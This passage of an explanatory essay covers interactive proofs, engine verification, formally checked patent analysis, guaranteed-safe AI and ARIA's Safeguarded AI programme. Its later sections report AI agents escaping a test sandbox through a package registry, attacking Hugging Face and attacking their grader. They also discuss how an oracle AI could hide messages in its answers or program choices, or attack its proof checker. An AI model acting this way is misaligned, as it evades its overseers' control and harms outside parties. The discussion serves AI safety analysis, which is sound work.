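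For example, g(x, y) = x + xy has the values 0, 0, 1 and 2 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the sum is 3. The checker could add up these four values directly, but with 100 variables there would be 2^100 of them. To keep the numbers small, both sides work modulo a prime, here 101.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 3.
2. The prover adds up the values over y and sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 3X. The checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 0 + 3 = 3.
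3. The checker picks 5 at random. The claim is now that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 3 · 5 = 15.
4. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 5 + 5Y. The checker confirms that 5 + 10 = 15.
5. The checker picks 7 at random. The claim is now that g(5, 7) = 5 + 5 · 7 = 40.
6. The checker works out g(5, 7) = 5 + 35 = 40 from the original formula and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. The honest answer, 3X, would fail immediately, so the prover might send 1 + 2X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 3 = 4. This agrees with 3X only at X = 1. When the checker picks 5, the prover has to defend the value 1 + 2 · 5 = 11, although the true value is 15. The prover might then send 1 + 9Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 10 = 11. When the checker picks 7, this polynomial gives 64 instead of 40, and the checker rejects.

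The prover escapes only if a random number happens to be one where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. With n variables and a prime p, a cheating prover therefore succeeds with probability at most

n · d / p.

In the example this is 2 · 1 / 101, or about 2%. For 100 variables, degree 3 and a prime near 10^18, it is about 3 in 10^16. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of a bound of this form. The checker must also enforce the degree limit. Otherwise, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals 1 at X = 0 and agrees with 3X at the other 100 points. Its values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4, and the first random number would almost always fail to expose the false claim.

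Random questions work here because a false total forces the prover to send a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere, so checking one random point is very likely to reveal the error. They don't work for finding a single wrong result in the Othello data.

The questions must also be unpredictable. A prover who knew that the first number would be 5 could send 23 + 59X. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 5 is 15, the true value, so the prover could answer honestly from then on. A written record of the conversation is therefore a certificate for someone who wasn't there only if that person trusts how the questions were chosen.

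### From sums to games

The protocol can also show that a logical formula has no solution, as *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024) describes. A clause such as x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5 becomes 1 − (1 − x3)(1 − x4)(1 − x5), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The product of these expressions over all clauses is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other assignment, so summing it over all assignments counts the solutions.

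For the Pythagorean formula, the claim would be that the sum is 0. With a prime just above 2^6494, a positive count could not be mistaken for 0, and the prover's messages would total about 51 megabytes instead of 200 terabytes. But the prover would need sums over up to 2^6493 assignments, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate them.

Adi Shamir extended the method to formulas with quantifiers. If a and b are the values of a formula for x = 0 and x = 1, "for every x" becomes a · b, and "there is an x" becomes a + b − a · b. Repeating these steps would make the degree grow exponentially, so the protocol repeatedly replaces x² with x, which has the same value when x is 0 or 1. According to *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017), the number of rounds in Shamir's protocol grows at most in proportion to n², and the checker runs in polynomial time.

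Every problem in PSPACE therefore has an interactive proof. Every problem with an interactive proof is also in PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations and calculate the best prover's chance of success. This result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (2026) shows that two messages are enough if the prover and the checker can exchange quantum information.

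A chess engine's moves still can't be checked this way today. Shamir's prover needs only polynomial memory, but every known method takes exponential time in general. A prover for a chess claim would have to answer exact questions about the whole tree of possible games, which an engine never calculates. Prospects are better for computations that someone can actually carry out. *The Round Complexity of Proofs in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (2024) notes that researchers have used sum-check in "doubly-efficient" protocols, in which the prover's work is manageable too. In principle, such a protocol could confirm the Othello searches without repeating them.

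### Judging an engine by its results

Chess engines such as Stockfish look some way ahead and then use a neural network to estimate which side is better. The estimate comes with no certificate, so the main reason to trust it is the engine's record.

That record can be very strong. In *Tablebase suggestion*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, Jouni Uski posted the results of 50,000 games between Stockfish and a version that could consult six-piece endgame tables. The version without tables won 13,671 games, lost 13,853 and drew the rest. It finished 1.26 Elo rating points behind, with a margin of error of 1.46, so the difference could be chance. Stockfish's evaluation and search were nearly as good as exact knowledge of these endgames, at least for winning games.

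But an engine with such a record can still be wrong about a particular position. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes an engine moving its pieces back and forth without progress in a position that the tables show is winning. The same is true of people. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov reached an endgame with only one drawing move in the ninth game of their 1984 world championship match. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this, and Lichess's tables now confirm it.

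A win also doesn't show that every move was right, because the opponent may have missed the refutation. A more direct test is to compare the engine's verdicts with the exact results in endgame tables. If the engine made no errors on 3,000 random seven-piece positions, its error rate on such positions would probably be below one in a thousand, since a higher rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. That score would be weak evidence about positions with 30 pieces, and the estimated error rate might not hold for unusual seven-piece positions chosen to mislead the engine. Takizawa suspects that Edax's estimates had large systematic errors in Othello positions that rarely occur in real games.

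An engine's track record is evidence about that engine, so it matters who or what chose the move, and a new version needs its own track record. But the strategy tree for moving the king to c6 is equally convincing whether it came from Stockfish or a beginner.

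## Patent comparisons and AI safety: proofs that rest on unproved inputs

Chess engines can be tested against endgame tables, which give exact answers. Most questions about the world have no such table, but a proof may still cover part of the answer, as in patent law. A patent claim lists the features, called limitations, that define an invention, and a product literally infringes the claim only if it has all of them. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system in which a learned model compares a claim with a product's documentation, and Lean certifies a calculation based on the comparison.

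The model splits the claim into limitations and gives each one a score from 0 to 1 for its best match in the documentation. Some limitations depend on others. A limitation keeps its score only if everything it depends on reaches a threshold, here 0.65, and otherwise its score becomes 0. The "coverage" is the weighted average of the resulting scores. Koomullil's small example comes from an invented claim about a memory module:

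| Limitation | Depends on | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed circuit board | nothing | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Memory devices mounted on the board | the board | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Organised into a first number of ranks | the memory devices | 2.0 | 0.82 |

All three keep their scores, so the coverage is

(0.3 · 0.90 + 1.0 · 0.87 + 2.0 · 0.82) / 3.3 = 2.78 / 3.3 ≈ 84.2%.

Lean proves that the dependencies don't run in a circle, that the coverage follows from the scores by this formula, and that the coverage lies between 0 and 100%. The proof doesn't show whether 0.87 is the right score for the memory devices. If a patent lawyer had given them 0.60 instead, the memory devices would miss the threshold and the score for the ranks would drop to 0. The coverage would then be 0.87 / 3.3, or about 26.4%, and Lean would accept a certificate for that figure too.

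The weights and the threshold are also inputs that the system's designers choose. A coverage score of 84.2% doesn't settle whether the product infringes, because a product that lacks even one limitation doesn't literally infringe. Courts sometimes find infringement anyway if the product does something equivalent. For that analysis, someone must supply yes-or-no answers to legal questions, such as whether an alternative was unforeseeable when the applicant narrowed the claim. Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures that people enter. The mathematics is also incomplete, since most of the theorems about the other kinds of patent analysis exist only as informal sketches.

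Every proof about the world depends on an unproved description of it. To prove a theorem about a memory module in Lean, someone has to describe the module in Lean's language. The theorem is about that description, and Lean can't check whether the description matches the physical module.

### Diagnoses and forecasts

Suppose 1% of people like a certain patient have a disease. A test detects 90% of cases, but 9% of healthy people also test positive. Out of 10,000 such people, 90 sick and 891 healthy people would test positive, so a patient who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. If 10% of people like the patient had the disease, the chance would be about 53%.

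A proof assistant can certify both calculations. The doctor still has to judge which one applies, for instance by considering whether the patient was tested because of symptoms or in a routine screening. A biopsy or the course of the illness may eventually confirm the diagnosis, but the doctor often has to choose a treatment before then.

Even the outcome may not show whether a forecast was right, since a forecast of a 70% chance of rain may be correct even if the day stays dry. Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that no verifier can exist for such a claim, because the true probability depends on the world rather than on mathematical definitions.

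A forecaster's track record is evidence, but predicting tomorrow's weather from it requires further assumptions. Suppose it rained on 700 of 1,000 past days with similar weather maps. If those days were independent and all had the same chance of rain, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem, the share of rainy days in a sample of this size differs from the true chance by more than 4.3 percentage points at most 5% of the time. Lean can check a proof of the theorem, but the theorem's conditions hold only roughly, because rainy days tend to come in runs and the climate changes.

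### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want certificates for what AI systems do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen after each action the AI might take, including how uncertain this is.
- The *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. It might require the probability of a collision to stay below some limit.
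- The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI, or a particular output from it, meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof or a weaker assurance, such as a bound on the probability of failure.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, since it is only the generator. Dalrymple and colleagues think testing is not enough for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car may complete a million miles safely, but if human drivers then become more aggressive around such cars, that record no longer reflects current driving conditions.

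Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will contain errors, and give a simple formula for the effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 1/10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it, just as someone has to decide whether 0.87 is a fair score for the memory devices.

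The specification is also difficult to write, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, but an AI that optimises for the substitute may improve the measurement without reducing harm. For example, a chatbot optimised to reduce complaints could discourage people from complaining. Narrow specifications avoid much of this problem. One proposed application is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

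### Missing models and conservative ones

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no engineered system has a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain bugs in the code, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

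Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus will do would mean simulating the virus and the body over several years. It isn't clear whose mind to model for misinformation, because anyone might read a chatbot's answer. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

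A proof about a machine may also fail to describe the one the buyer has. The buyer's machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, or someone may have altered it since the proof was written. Dickson concludes that physical systems would need continuous inspection. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it or confirm that it is the system the proof describes.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds is equally sceptical about proofs in biology. He estimates that a proof of the kind proposed for DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

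Supporters answer that these criticisms target a bolder proposal than the actual one. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that a synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. Agustin Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, adds that the framework allows bounds on the probability of harm and doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the main technical reply, arguing that a world model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could really happen. Formal methods researchers call this a *sound overapproximation*. Flyspeck used the same idea when it replaced π with 3.15 to loosen an inequality.

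A car braking from a speed of v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ measures the grip of the tyres and g is 9.81 m/s². If a model assumes only that μ is at least 0.3, it can't predict exactly where a car braking from 20 metres per second will stop, but it guarantees a stop within 68 metres. On ice with μ = 0.1, the car would need 204 metres. The proof would still be valid, but the guarantee would fail because the model's assumption about μ excluded a real possibility.

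Ammann applies this to viruses. One could compare each protein that a DNA sequence encodes with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any combination might let a virus in. This doesn't require simulating a body, but because it is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and such DNA doesn't need to get in by itself. Ammann acknowledges that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

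To guard against errors in the model, Ammann suggests monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if the measurements depart from the predictions. It is then enough to prove that the main controller always keeps the system in a region from which the backup can recover. The car, for example, could drive in any way that always left enough room for the backup to stop it.

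A critic replying to Ammann's post on LessWrong called the idea of useful sound overapproximations "risible" and said that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The remark about monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring can show when the model is wrong, but only if the sensors detect the problem in time.

The doubts about overapproximation are more serious when the system includes people. Another commenter on the post asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction would rule out almost nothing, so it could hardly prove a conversation safe. Ammann doesn't consider the framework promising for chatbots and recommends it for well-understood systems, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

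### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing these ideas in a £59 million programme that began in 2024. According to the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

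The early projects included physical and commercial applications. The University of Oxford (2025) announced one that would use probabilistic models and a verification tool called PRISM to test AI systems that manage business processes. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test applications.

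The programme has changed course twice. In November 2025 it dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, because general AI systems were improving quickly. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency would more likely than not have found no team worth selecting. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to open-source tools for modelling and verification.

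ARIA then cancelled the next round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, describes a red team that will use AI tools to attack the verified products. Such attacks can reveal mistaken assumptions that a proof checker can't detect.

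ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world, so they don't prove the critics right. But funding has shifted towards software, where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds also think formal verification is useful. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, may still include later demonstrations on energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA acknowledges in the revised plan that as AI takes over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

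### Claims about every future step

In July 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents on hacking tasks in an isolated test environment. Only the package registry, which supplied software to the environment, had a restricted connection to the internet. The agents escaped through it, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. Kang and Kim use the incident to explain why tests can't establish safety, while a single checked proof can establish a theorem. They compare two kinds of statement:

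- "Program P is safe" means that for every input x and every number of steps s, P does not break the safety rule within s steps.
- "Statement T is provable" means that there is a p that is a proof of T.

A computer can check any single run of a system or any single candidate proof. One bad run refutes the claim that every run is safe, but no number of good runs proves it. Logicians call "every" statements of this kind Π₁. The claim that a proof exists is a "there is" statement, which they call Σ₁. One valid proof establishes it, but it can't be refuted by failed attempts, however many there are.

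Better AI can choose better tests, but it can't remove this difference. Suppose a testing program tries a limited number of inputs on each program it receives and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. Its reports of violations are always correct. If it wrongly reported "safe" for only finitely many programs, we could give it a list of those exceptions, and the corrected version would judge every program correctly. But no method can do this for all programs, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. The testing program must therefore wrongly report "safe" for infinitely many programs.

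People can still prove that a particular program is safe. Imagine a program that starts with the number 0 and lets the user either add 2 or double the number at each step. The rule is that it must never reach 7. Nobody can test every sequence of choices, but a short proof covers them all:

1. The starting number, 0, is even.
2. Adding 2 to an even number, or doubling it, gives an even number.
3. 7 is odd, so the program never reaches it.

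The property "the number is even" is called an *invariant*. Proofs about real software often use invariants too, though finding them is much harder.

Mathematics also has important statements of the "every" form. Robin's version of the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about every number above 5,040, and a single exception would refute it. The logical form therefore doesn't make safety harder to prove than a theorem. According to Kang and Kim, the difference is that a mathematician who can't prove a conjecture has lost some time, whereas a company that can't prove its test environment safe may use it anyway because the tests went well.

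A safety proof also assumes that the real system can do nothing that the model of it can't, an assumption that a theorem about the zeta function doesn't need. In its tests, OpenAI treated the registry as a way to fetch software packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

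### An AI that only supplies proofs

One way to avoid modelling the world is to let an AI answer only mathematical questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, considered an extreme version called the ZF provability oracle. People choose a statement in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics. A checker then outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Nobody reads the proof, and the equipment is destroyed afterwards.

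If the checker is sound, people can accept a 1 even from a hostile AI. They learn very little from a 0, because the statement may have no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one or withheld it. By choosing whether to answer, the AI gains only one bit of influence per question. But over twenty questions that it could answer, its pattern of answers and refusals could still encode any of about a million messages.

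The arrangement also gives the AI a reason to attack the checker. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI's agents first attacked the program that graded their work. The 2026 bugs in Lean's kernel and runtime would have been dangerous in this arrangement, since a proof that corrupts the checker's memory might do more than get itself wrongly accepted. The checker would need both a soundness proof and strong isolation from other computers.

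Yudkowsky thought the complete arrangement might well be safe but nearly useless for protecting the world from other AI systems. It could settle whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in ZF, but not which treatment a patient should have or which policy a government should adopt, because neither question can be stated as a theorem until someone has built a model and decided what counts as a good outcome. He expected little benefit even in his own mathematical research on AI, because most of the work was finding the right theorems, not proving them. Letting the AI suggest theorems would help, but it would also let the AI steer the research.

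This probably underrates the oracle's value for software. Once a program and the processor have formal descriptions, whether the program can ever write outside its own memory is a precise question, and a reliable answer is very useful to the people who run the program. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a less restricted version of the oracle for such work, an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and builds up a library of formal facts.

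The risk grows again if the AI also writes the program. A specification usually allows many different programs, and the AI could use its choice among them to pass on a hidden message or add behaviour that the specification doesn't forbid. A choice among a million acceptable programs can carry about 20 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or refuse. This works for sorting a particular list of numbers, which has just one correct result, but not for writing a sorting program, because there are endless ways to write one.
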